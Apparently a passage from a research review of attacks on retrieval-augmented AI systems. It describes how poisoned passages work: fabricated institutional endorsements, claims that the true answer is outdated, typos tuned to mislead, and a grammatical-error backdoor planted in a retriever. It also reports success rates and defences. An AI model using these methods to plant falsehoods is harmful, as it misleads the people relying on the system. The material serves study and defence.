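The attacker also knew the exact questions in advance. When GPT-4 reworded them, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%, so the attack doesn't depend on an exact match. All these questions had one short answer. A request for a comparison or an explanation might draw on more sources and leave more room for doubt. The models tested, which included PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are also several generations old, so the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

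Finally, the experiment began with the passages already in the corpus. The 6.5% estimate by Carlini and colleagues doesn't show that an attacker could put them there. It covers one edit to an average article, whereas PoisonedRAG needs five passages on one chosen subject. Suppose that an attacker edited five articles and that each edit had an independent 6.5% chance. All five would enter the snapshot about once in 860,000 attempts:

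$$0.065^5 \approx 0.0000012.$$

Real edits wouldn't be independent, and the attacker could put all five statements into one article. But then the attacker wouldn't control where the corpus builder's software splits the text into passages, and volunteers would see the same odd claim five times in one article. An attack that needs only one passage would be much more practical.

### Attacks with a single passage

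*One Shot Dominance* (2025) gives three reasons why a lone false passage often fails. The reader tends to choose an answer that several passages share, it tends to choose one that fits its parametric knowledge, and a question pasted in front of a statement looks unnatural. The paper introduces AuthChain, an attack designed to address all three. An AuthChain passage covers every person, thing and relationship in the question, so the reader doesn't have to piece the answer together from several sources. The passage also claims support from a suitable institution and gives a recent date.

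With one passage per question, AuthChain had an average success rate of 77.8% on Natural Questions across six readers, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. PoisonedRAG, cut to one passage, averaged 56%. Almost none of the difference came from retrieval. For a single passage, and ignoring the rare case where the reader gives the false answer without seeing it,

$$\text{ASR} = \text{retrieval rate} \times \text{success rate once retrieved}.$$

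The retriever selected AuthChain's passages slightly less often than PoisonedRAG's (for 94% of the questions versus 97%), but AuthChain's succeeded much more often once selected. Dividing each attack's overall success rate by its retrieval rate gives a success rate after retrieval of about 83% for AuthChain and 58% for PoisonedRAG.

A further experiment isolated the effect of claimed authority. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They made plain false documents by replacing the correct answer in real documents with a wrong one, then made a second version with claims of authority. They also tested mixing in true documents. The table gives the attack success rates.

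| Reader | Half true: plain | Half true: with authority | Three-quarters true: plain | Three-quarters true: with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

When three-quarters of the documents were true, a plain false document misled GPT-4o on 2.5% of the questions. Adding an invented endorsement raised this to 46.1%. The plain false document resembles an honest mistake because it has one wrong answer in otherwise real text. The gap supports the earlier warning against using the success of deliberate attacks to judge the effect of ordinary errors, at least for facts the model already knows.

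AuthChain's false passages are persuasive partly because each one covers the whole question, and this can also help true passages. When the researchers rewrote true documents to do the same and mixed them with an equal number of false ones, the readers' average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%.

In CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, the injected passage includes the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is easy for most factual questions. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 85% to 97% of the time with four OpenAI models as readers, compared with 52% to 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG with one passage.

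A claim that many sources are out of date is hard to counter with true passages, because a passage that gives the correct answer looks like one of those outdated sources. When Zhang and colleagues gave the reader additional correct information, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. The reader could not check whether the supposed correction was real.

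*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack of the same name that combines the two approaches. The injected passage says that people used to accept the correct answer, invents events that overturned it, and lists several authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. The table compares the four attacks on Natural Questions, each with one passage. The 48% for PoisonedRAG comes from its own paper and is for one planted passage among five retrieved. The last column comes from Lu and colleagues' tests of all four attacks.

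| Attack | What the passage claims | ASR in the attack's own paper | ASR in tests by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | The false answer, as a plain fact | 48% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG (two versions) | The correct answer is out of date | 85–97% | 47–77% |
| AuthChain | An institution recently confirmed the false answer | 74–81% | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | New events overturned the old answer, and many authorities agree | 86–91% | 86–91% |

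In both columns, a plain false statement did worst and a statement with a reason to distrust the alternatives did better. The ranking of the other attacks is much less certain. CorruptRAG did far worse in the later tests than in its own paper, perhaps because the readers were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters rather than OpenAI's. The success measure also differed. A language model judged each answer and didn't count a case as a success if the system had given the false answer before the attack. Lu and colleagues ran each test once and could not guarantee that they tested every attack on the same questions.

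The small corpus was a bigger limitation. For Natural Questions, it contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, plus 100 planted ones. Nearly half the corpus was false, and there was little more than one relevant genuine passage for each planted one, so the planted passages were almost certain to be retrieved. The 86% to 91% results are therefore some evidence of how small models handle a direct conflict between two texts, but very little evidence of whether one planted passage would be retrieved from a corpus of 21 million.

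The tests give some evidence that a planted passage's rank matters less than its content. A planted passage ranked first for 90% of the Natural Questions queries under PoisonedRAG and only 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG misled the readers at least about twice as often. The comparison is rough because these rankings count any planted passage, including those meant for other questions.

### When the system cuts up the text

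Most of these experiments put the attacker's text into the corpus as a complete passage. In practice, an attacker would usually have to put it inside a longer document, which the system would then cut into chunks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that earlier attacks became much weaker under these conditions. A cut can separate the words that get the text retrieved from the words that state the false answer. Even if the false text stays whole, it shares a chunk with unrelated sentences, which can lower its retrieval score.

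Longer injected texts are more likely to be split. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words and the system used chunks of 128 tokens. English text usually has more tokens than words, so a typical AuthChain text would not fit in one chunk. It would also be too long for one of DPR's 100-word Wikipedia passages. A ToxicRAG text at the default limit of 220 words would span at least three DPR passages, and the retriever might select the part about invented events without the part that gives the new answer. PoisonedRAG's short statements are less likely to be split, though they can still fall across a boundary.

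Hu and colleagues built an attack, also called Confundo, to survive this treatment. They trained a small language model to write false texts of about 30 words. During training, they cut each text at a random point and rewarded the model according to the more effective piece, so it learned to write texts that still worked when split. They also rewarded it for texts that worked on reworded questions and read fluently.

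The main test used questions about the *Harry Potter* books, with three retrieved chunks per question and Llama3-8B as the reader. Confundo succeeded on 88% of the questions and AuthChain, the best of the earlier attacks, on 54%. Without the training for split texts and reworded questions, Confundo's rate fell to 59%. The fully trained version's rate stayed between 86% and 92% with other readers, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting documents therefore weakened attacks that weren't designed for it, but gave much less protection against Confundo.

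The evidence on reworded questions conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that rewording reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%, compared with 7% for Confundo. In *One Shot Dominance*, rewording barely affected AuthChain, whose success rate with GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 75% to 74%. The two experiments used different questions, corpora and numbers of retrieved passages. One possible explanation is that a complete AuthChain passage still scores well enough to be retrieved when the question is reworded, while a fragment of one does not.

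Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that rescores each retrieved passage by reading it together with the question. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, report that many earlier attacks weaken substantially after reranking, because a reranker favours passages that answer the question clearly on their own. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) likewise reports significant drops for existing attacks in systems with a reranker. Nie, Li and colleagues also measured how much of its retrieval score a planted document kept in its best chunk. At a chunk size of 128, the median was 32% for PoisonedRAG and 81% for an attack they designed with chunking in mind. A document that fits in one chunk would keep its full score, so this loss applies to longer ones.

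Hu and colleagues found that a reranker had a smaller effect, lowering Confundo's success rate from 88% to 78% and hardly changing AuthChain's. This may be because their reranker changed the order of the retrieved chunks, which matters little if the reader receives them all anyway. In the system that Nie and colleagues describe, the reranker passes on only the best of the retrieved chunks, so it can remove a planted one.

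Hu and colleagues tested Confundo on *Harry Potter* questions, news articles and scanned documents, but not on Wikipedia. The texts it generates are fluent by the perplexity measure described earlier, but this can be because they repeat one claim in slightly different words, which makes them easy for a language model to predict. A volunteer reading an encyclopaedia article would probably find such repetition strange and delete it.

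## Can spelling errors alone cause wrong answers?

The attacks described so far mislead the reader model with a false statement. Typos can too, even when the passage still contains the right answer, if software picks the most harmful ones. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, GARAG (Genetic Attack on RAG), and reports average success rates of about 70% to 77%. Far fewer attacks led to a wrong answer, and the evidence that ordinary typos mislead a reader model is even weaker.

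### How GARAG picks its typos

GARAG starts with a question, a Wikipedia passage that the retriever found for it, and a correct answer that the reader gave from that passage. It misspells one in five of the passage's tokens, but none that make up the answer. It uses four kinds of typo, shown here with invented examples for the word "villain".

| Kind of typo | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
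| Inner shuffle | Reorders some letters of a word | vlilain |
| Truncation | Cuts up to three letters off the start or end | villa |
| Keyboard typo | Replaces one letter with a neighbouring key | villsin |
| Natural typo | Copies a common human error from Wikipedia's edit history | villian |

Truncation can turn a word into a different real word, as "villa" shows, so a few of these typos may change what a sentence means. A person can still recognise most of the misspelled words. They can be harder for a language model to process, because it may encode a familiar word as one token but split the misspelling into several unfamiliar pieces.

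The program looks for typos that do two things at once. They should make the misspelt copy score higher with the retriever than the clean passage does, and they should make the reader less likely to give the correct answer. The relevance ratio measures the first. If $r(d,q)$ is the retriever's dot-product score for passage $d$ and question $q$, and $d'$ is the misspelt copy, then

$$L_{\text{relevance}}(d') = \frac{e^{\,r(d,q)}}{e^{\,r(d',q)}}.$$

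The exponentials are there only to keep the ratio positive when a score is negative. A value below 1 means that the misspelt copy outscores the clean passage. The generation ratio compares the probability of the correct answer $a$ when the reader sees each version:

$$L_{\text{generation}}(d') = \frac{p(a \mid d', q)}{p(a \mid d, q)}.$$

A value below 1 here means that the typos made the correct answer less likely.

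Calculating these ratios doesn't require either model's parameters, so Cho and colleagues call the attack black-box. But it does require the retriever's score and the reader's probabilities for every version of the passage that the program tries, which is more access than PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker has.

GARAG searches with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding. It starts with 25 copies of the passage, each with its own random typos. In each round it takes ten pairs of copies and swaps some typos within each pair (crossover). It then corrects some of the offspring's typos and adds the same number elsewhere (mutation), so the total stays at one in five. It compares the old and new copies and keeps the best (selection). Copies that no other copy beats on both ratios come first, and among those it ranks the ones least like the rest higher, to keep the pool varied. The search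 stops when the best copy outscores the clean passage and makes the reader answer wrongly, or after 25 rounds. Even with only one offspring per pair, a full search tries 275 misspelt versions of the passage.

One test question asks who sang the first line of "We Are the World". The passage lists seven singers for the first verse, including Lionel Richie and Stevie Wonder, followed by Michael Jackson and Diana Ross on the first chorus. The answer key accepted any of the seven. GARAG left those seven names intact but misspelt words around them, so that the song "pens with" the seven singers and Jackson and Ross complete the first "choruc". The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 answered correctly from the clean passage but answered Michael Jackson from the misspelt one.

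### What counts as a success

Cho and colleagues tested GARAG on random samples from the question sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They used two retrievers, DPR and Contriever, and five open models from 2023 as readers. An attack counts as a success if both ratios are below 1. The table gives averages across the three question sets, with the DPR figure before the Contriever figure.

| Reader | Both ratios below 1 | Exact match after the attack | Reply contains the right answer |
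|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 70.1% / 76.6% | 77.1% / 75.0% | 81.3% / 79.6% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 70.8% / 74.2% | 81.9% / 80.7% | 87.3% / 87.3% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 69.8% / 73.9% | 57.2% / 55.1% | 79.3% / 76.9% |
| Vicuna, 13B | 70.8% / 74.7% | 58.4% / 53.5% | 83.2% / 79.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 69.5% / 75.9% | 66.7% / 63.1% | 96.5% / 95.3% |

The first column differs from the usual attack success rate because an attack can count as a success without causing a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the typos raise a passage's retrieval score from 80.0 to 80.1 and lower the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 85%. The relevance ratio is then about 0.90 and the generation ratio about 0.94, so the attack counts as a success, though the reader will almost certainly still answer correctly.

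The share of successes that really cost an answer can be worked out from the table. Whenever an attack failed, the researchers gave the reader the clean passage, which it had already answered correctly. All the lost answers therefore came from successful attacks. For the smaller Llama 2 with DPR, the share is

$$\frac{100 - 81.3}{70.1} \approx 27\%.$$

Across the ten combinations, the reply lacked the right answer in only 5% to 31% of the "successes", so at least two-thirds of them still contained it.

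This measure also shows a larger difference between the small and large versions of Llama 2. Cho and colleagues' success rate is nearly the same for both, but the large version lost the right answer on 12.7% of the questions and the small one on about 19% to 20%.

Exact match also overstates the damage by marking correct answers wrong when they include extra words. The typos lowered Mistral's score to between 63% and 67%, mostly by making its replies wordier, but over 95% of the replies still contained the right answer. For example, when asked who goes to the Olympics in the television series *Make It or Break It*, Mistral replied "Kaylie goes to the Olympics". The reply failed the test, although "Kaylie" was on the list of accepted answers.

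Each reader also had only one passage, so no second passage could supply a clean version of the same fact. One misspelt token in five, or about 20 words in a 100-word passage, is far more than anyone would expect in a Wikipedia article.

GPT-3.5, the only commercial model tested, was more resistant. On Natural Questions, both ratios fell below 1 for 50.0% of cases with DPR and 60.3% with Contriever. Exact match fell to 88.2% and 83.6%, respectively.

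### A baseline of 100

The test included only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the clean passage, so exact match and the looser measure both started at 100%. A real system gets many questions wrong even without typos. If it answers half of all questions correctly and typos spoil a fifth of those answers, its accuracy falls by ten percentage points rather than twenty.

A sample of only correct answers also includes some that were correct by a narrow margin or by luck. One item asks for the third-largest US state. The passage is about the population of the western states and mentions California in passing, without comparing the states by size. The smaller Vicuna model gave an accepted answer with the clean text but said "Oregon" after the attack. The passage never supported the answer, so it is hard to say what the typos took away. Almost any disturbance would make some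 answers like this one wrong.

An experiment shows how large this effect can be. GARAG chose its typos for the original wording of the Natural Questions items, and GPT-3.5 then reworded the questions. The table gives exact-match scores for the smaller Llama 2 with Contriever.

| Question | Clean passage | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 70.1% |
| Reworded | 79.1% | 75.1% |

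Rewording the question lowered the score by 20.9 points even with no typos in the passage. Adding the typos lowered it by only another 4 points, compared with 29.9 on the wording GARAG had chosen them for. Most of their effect therefore came from fitting them to one exact question.

Four points may be too low an estimate, because both ratios were below 1 for only 44.1% of the reworded questions. If the researchers again used the clean passage for the rest, the loss among questions that came with a misspelt passage was about 9 points (4.0 ÷ 0.441), which is still small for text with a fifth of its tokens misspelt.

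### Typos and retrieval

Cho and colleagues also added the misspelt copies to the corpus and measured retrieval with mean average precision (MAP@100). This score is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first 100 results. On Natural Questions, the score fell from .417 to .356 with DPR and from .248 to .219 with Contriever.

This fall in the score may not hurt anyone. A misspelt copy still contains the answer, so if the scoring had counted it as relevant, ranking it above the original should have left the score about the same or raised it. The fall suggests that the scoring counted the copies as irrelevant. If so, much of the fall comes from ranking usable copies above the originals.

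When a real Wikipedia passage contains a typo, there is no clean copy to retrieve instead. The typo can lower the passage's retrieval score enough to drop it out of the top-k. GARAG searches for typos that raise the score, so its results can't show how often ordinary typos make a system miss a passage.

Cho and colleagues varied the share of misspelt tokens up to 90% and found that lower shares were more disruptive. They suggest that retrievers, which learn mostly from clean text, reject badly misspelt passages, while a passage with a few typos gets through and still causes errors in the reader model.

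That may be true of retrievers, but the scoring rule alone would produce the same pattern. A passage with most of its words misspelt rarely outscores the clean version. The attack then fails, the reader receives the clean passage, and the answer counts as correct, however unreadable the misspelt copy was. In a real corpus, the system would either miss the damaged passage or pass it to the reader, and either could lead to a wrong answer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) gave language models damaged text without a clean copy to substitute, and accuracy fell steadily as they damaged more of it. The claim that fewer typos do more damage is best read as a finding about when GARAG succeeds.

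### Which typos hurt the reader?

Typos do much less harm to the reader model when they aren't chosen to mislead it. In the test with Contriever and the smaller Llama 2, GARAG's usual search made the correct answer less likely for 91.1% of the Natural Questions items. When the researchers had it search only for typos that raised the retrieval score, that figure dropped to 18.0%, and exact match fell only to 94.4%. A different search method aimed at the retriever, which picked words by how much deleting them changed the score, made the correct answer less likely for 56.6% of items and left exact match at 89.2%, so the harm depends heavily on the method. The typos from these two retriever-only searches weren't random, but they are the closest thing in the paper to random typos.

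The kind of typo made less difference. With only one of the four kinds available, exact match fell to between 71.2% and 78.0%, compared with 70.1% for all four together. The most effective change was adding up to three punctuation marks to the start or end of chosen words, leaving the letters intact. This pushed both ratios below 1 in 86.7% of cases and lowered exact match to 68.9%. Extraction software can also leave stray punctuation, but it can't target the places where it does the most harm.

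### Would a grammar checker help?

Cho and colleagues tested whether a grammar checker could filter out the misspelt passages by running one on text from before and after the attack. It flagged about half of the clean passages and, when the typos were few, missed about a quarter of the misspelt ones.

A filter like this would be useless on a large corpus. Suppose one passage in every thousand has been attacked and the checker catches three-quarters of those. In a million passages, it would flag 750 attacked ones and about 499,500 harmless ones, or 666 false alarms for every attack it caught. One likely reason for the false alarms is that DPR's passages often begin or end mid-sentence.

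Correcting the text would at least keep the passages, but spell checkers also make mistakes. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), which tests typos in users' questions, warns that a spell checker requires extra computation and can be inaccurate on specialised terms such as "agentic", a recent AI word that is often wrongly flagged. An encyclopaedia contains many foreign names and technical terms, and a wrongly "corrected" surname could turn a harmless typo into a factual error.

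Developers can also train the reader on misspelt text. Cho and colleagues dismiss this as too expensive for models with more than a billion parameters, but Garg and Beck did it with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model generally became more robust, most clearly at answering factual questions from a passage, including passages with misspellings. The best amount of damage to train on varied with the task.

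Garg and Beck also tried to predict failures before the model wrote anything. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state after its first layer. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of damaged inputs, it caught 16% to 33% of all failures, while random flagging would catch 10%. A system could request a cleaner source for the flagged inputs, but it would still miss most failures.

### Grammatical errors as a hidden trigger

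Surface errors can be far more dangerous if an attacker has tampered with the retriever's training. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to match questions containing grammatical mistakes with passages containing them. They added mistakes to both the question and the answering passage in 20% of the training examples, and still paired each question with a correct passage. The mistakes, such as a wrong article or verb form, followed patterns in essays by learners of English.

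In the altered examples, the question and the right passage contain mistakes, but most of the wrong passages don't. The retriever can therefore learn to match faulty questions with faulty passages, regardless of their topics. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

The researchers then put mistakes into 10,000 of the 21 million passages (0.048%) in DPR's corpus. The table shows how often the tampered-with retriever selected at least one of the altered passages.

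| Question set | Top 5, correct question | Top 5, faulty question | Top 50, correct question | Top 50, faulty question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| TREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 4.7% | 73.5% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 6.1% | 74.0% |

When questions contained no errors, the tampered retriever found the right passages about as often as an untampered one, so a developer who tested it on clean text would not notice the tampering. Some mistakes triggered the attack much more often than others. On WebQuestions, wrong verb forms alone brought a planted passage into the top five for 20.4% of questions, while wrong prepositions did so for only 2.2%.

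Filtering the corpus didn't help. Long and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how natural each passage looked. This measure easily detected the near-gibberish strings of Zhong and colleagues but barely distinguished the planted passages from ordinary Wikipedia text. Rewording users' questions removed the trigger, but it can also change what a question means.

These figures cover only retrieval. The planted passages were unrelated to the questions. In one example, the retriever returned an advertisement for a skirt in response to a faulty question about the actor who plays Hagrid. Like the strings of Zhong and colleagues, such passages can displace useful ones but give the reader no answer. The main results also don't include an untampered retriever's performance on faulty questions, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the tampering. The attacker also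 needs influence over the corpus and a fifth of the training data. Nothing in the experiment suggests that ordinary mistakes in Wikipedia would trigger an untampered retriever in this way.

### Small edits that lift a passage into the results

*The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ReGENT, an attack that uses small edits to get a chosen document in front of the reader. ReGENT takes a document that ranks outside the top three for a question, replaces a few words with close substitutes, and adds the edited copy to the corpus. The substitutes are ordinary words, so a spelling or grammar check would find little. A program learns which substitutions work by trial and error on a stand-in retriever, which the researchers trained to imitate the real one.

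On 100 factual questions, with a corpus of more than 8.8 million passages, ReGENT changed 4.2% to 4.6% of a document's words on average. It caused wrong answers to 45% of the questions with Llama 3 8B as the reader, 44% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 40% with GPT-4o. On 100 topics of public debate, it altered about 3% of the words and changed the system's position 41% to 47% of the time.

The edits mattered mainly because they got the document retrieved. When the researchers chose substitutions only for their effect on retrieval, the attack with Llama 3 still succeeded on 40% of the factual questions. Also considering their effect on the reader model added only five percentage points. The content of the chosen document seems to have been the main cause of the wrong answers.

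Adding the desired answer to the corpus, a much cruder method, did almost as well as ReGENT. With the same reader, it worked on 40% of the factual questions and 38% of the debate topics, compared with 45% and 47% for ReGENT. Each test had only 100 questions, so these differences could be due to chance. ReGENT has a clearer advantage over prompt injection in how natural its documents look. Human judges gave its factual documents 4.49 out of 5, and those from two prompt-injection attacks 1.68 and 1.50.

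### Tests on newer models

No published experiment seems to have added random typos throughout a Wikipedia corpus and measured both retrieval and answers with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest tests each leave out at least one of these elements.

Garg and Beck's study comes closest to testing this for the model that reads a passage and answers from it. Their five models included Qwen3-32B from 2025 and Gemma-4-31B from 2026. To test factual questions, they gave each model a short passage from SQuAD and misspelt randomly chosen words in both the passage and the question. They kept the first and last letters of each chosen word in place, shuffled the letters between, and left the answer itself intact. They also tried deleting words, replacing them with words such as "the" and "of", and inserting irrelevant sentences. Misspelling did less harm than deleting or replacing words, but more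 than adding irrelevant sentences. Of the three tasks they tried, answering factual questions from a passage was the most fragile. There was no retriever, so the test can't show whether a misspelt passage would have reached the model.

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, on questions about finance, economics and public policy. They put typos only in the questions. They reworded some documents by machine-translating them into another language and back, and removed the answer from others. A model passed if it gave the right answer or, when neither its memory nor the document contained one, said the information was missing.

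GPT-4.1 scored 0.645 out of 1 when the questions varied and 0.438 when the documents did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that changes to documents are the weakest point of every model they tested, but two of the nine models did worse in a separate test with documents from real retrievers. More importantly, the 0.438 is not evidence that surface changes confuse GPT-4.1, because the document score covers both reworded documents and documents with the answer removed. A model that handled every reworded document perfectly could still score badly by guessing when the answer was missing.

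Studies of realistic misspellings have mostly looked at tasks other than question answering. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. The mistakes lowered the average scores of nine models by 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points. This is probably the best indication of how much ordinary typos affect models, but the tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names and recognising what a user wants. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) attributes much of the robustness of language models to their ability to clean up damaged text internally, but covers only programming and mathematics. *RAGStress* (2026) puts numeric typos into documents, but a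 mistyped number is a factual error rather than a spelling error.

Scanned documents show how naturally occurring errors affect complete RAG systems. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) criticises GARAG for using only artificial errors in plain text, and studies mistakes made by optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), answer accuracy on history books ranged from 8.6% to 83.5% depending on the OCR program, compared with 100% for a perfect transcript. The language model compensated for poor transcripts of some types of document, but for another type the system answered only 53.0% of the questions even though the software had read 82.9% of the text correctly.

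OCR can lose whole stretches of text or damage the answer itself, so the accuracy lost to OCR errors doesn't show how much a misspelt word alone reduces accuracy. Wikipedia's text is digital from the start, so its corpora don't go through OCR. The closest equivalent there is a number lost when the text is extracted, which a model can't recover however well it reads typos.

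## What happens when a passage gets one fact wrong?

Unlike GARAG's typos, which left the right answer in the passage, a factual error replaces it with a wrong one, often in a sentence that reads well. The model then has to answer from either the passage or what it learned in training. In *RAGStress*, a test from October 2026, all five models answered fewer questions correctly with such passages than with none, and one model's accuracy fell from 83% to 30%. Earlier experiments had already found that models readily accept a passage's wrong answer, though the first ones seemed to show the opposite.

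### From stubborn readers to trusting ones

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a genuine passage with another name, date, number or place. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When the researchers asked the model whom the US fought in the First World War, it still answered Germany.

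They counted how often the reader gave the original answer ($p_o$) and the substitute ($p_s$), and combined the two in a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The researchers had trained the readers, which were versions of Google's T5 language model, on question sets. The ratio was 27.1% for Natural Questions items whose answers had also appeared in that training, but only 1.5% for items whose answers had not. The readers therefore kept the original answer, despite the altered passage, mostly when that answer had appeared in training. On questions resembling the training data, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

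The ratio leaves out replies that gave neither answer, which were common. For example, after a swap made one passage say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the reader model translated the phrase as "the oiled bird".

Longpre and colleagues wanted reader models to follow the passage because facts change after training. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the 27.1% figure to 1.9%, but such training also makes a model more likely to accept false passages.

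Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that crude swaps are easy to detect because the surrounding text still fits the original answer. When "London" replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital, the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT ignored the swap. The researchers then had ChatGPT write new passages in which every detail fitted the wrong answer, and most models followed them. The table shows how often three models kept their original answer on PopQA, a question set built from the database Wikidata, as the mix of passages changed.

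| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

One supporting passage made a large difference, even when two others contradicted it. This helps explain why PoisonedRAG works so well when its passages fill all five places, and why its success rate falls as genuine passages replace some of them.

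A model that keeps its original answer may be keeping a wrong one. GPT-4 had answered nearly half of the PopQA questions wrongly from memory, and Xie and colleagues kept such cases in the test. In one example, a model credited the film *The Cardinal* to the wrong producer, and the passage that contradicted it named the right one. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama 2 kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4 barely changed.

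Nobody has found a simple mechanism inside the models that determines whether they follow the passage or their memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads seem to steer the model towards the passage and others towards its memory, but they can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

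### Small errors are more convincing than large ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the passage was. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including names, places and years from Wikipedia articles, and changed the answer in each source text by different amounts. One question asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct year was 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 when it had no passage.

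| Year in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 1975 |
| 1965 | 1965 |
| 1976 (correct) | 1976 |
| 1987 | 1977 |
| 2053 | 1975 |

GPT-4o repeated a plausible year from the passage but not the absurd ones. When the passage said 1987, it gave a year that matched neither the passage nor its answer from memory. In the other subjects, too, the model generally followed the passage less often when the passage was further from the model's own answer.

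The next table separates cases where the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong from cases where the reverse was true.

| Model | Followed a false passage | Accepted a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

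Claude Opus followed false passages about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted true ones just as often. A model can therefore resist errors without refusing corrections. The percentages in the middle column would be higher for subtle errors alone, because the errors tested included ridiculous ones, such as a birthplace called "Simpsonsopolis".

ClashEval changed years by much more than the off-by-one errors that Semnani and colleagues found to be common in Wikipedia. If smaller changes continue to be more convincing down to a single year, off-by-one errors would be among the most convincing.

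Models also followed the passage less when they were more confident in their own answer. In the subject where confidence had the largest effect, a 10-point rise in the probability of the model's own answer made it about 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage. Wu and colleagues used this pattern in a simple correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the passage and keeps the answer that ranks higher. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept a wrong answer despite a correct passage in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

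Adding four more documents on similar subjects also reduced the false one's influence. GPT-4o followed it 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%, but its accuracy with a correct document fell slightly, from 94.1% to 92.2%.

### The prompt can reverse the result

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, repeated this kind of test on newer models with 450 PopQA questions, each paired with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer in three arrangements. The last column covers only 100 questions, and the prompt for those questions also warned that the document might contain errors.

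| Model | False sentence, then the question | Model answers first, then sees the sentence | Prompt says to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The rates in the first column are high, but the models could answer only 40% to 62% of these questions from memory, so in many cases the false answer did not replace a correct one. Even so, Claude adopted the false answer 98.7% of the time for the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, where it would be most likely to answer correctly from memory.

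Every sentence in the test was false, so a model that ignored all documents would have scored perfectly. The reassuring results in the last column therefore can't show whether the instruction helps a model reject errors in particular or makes it reject true corrections as well.

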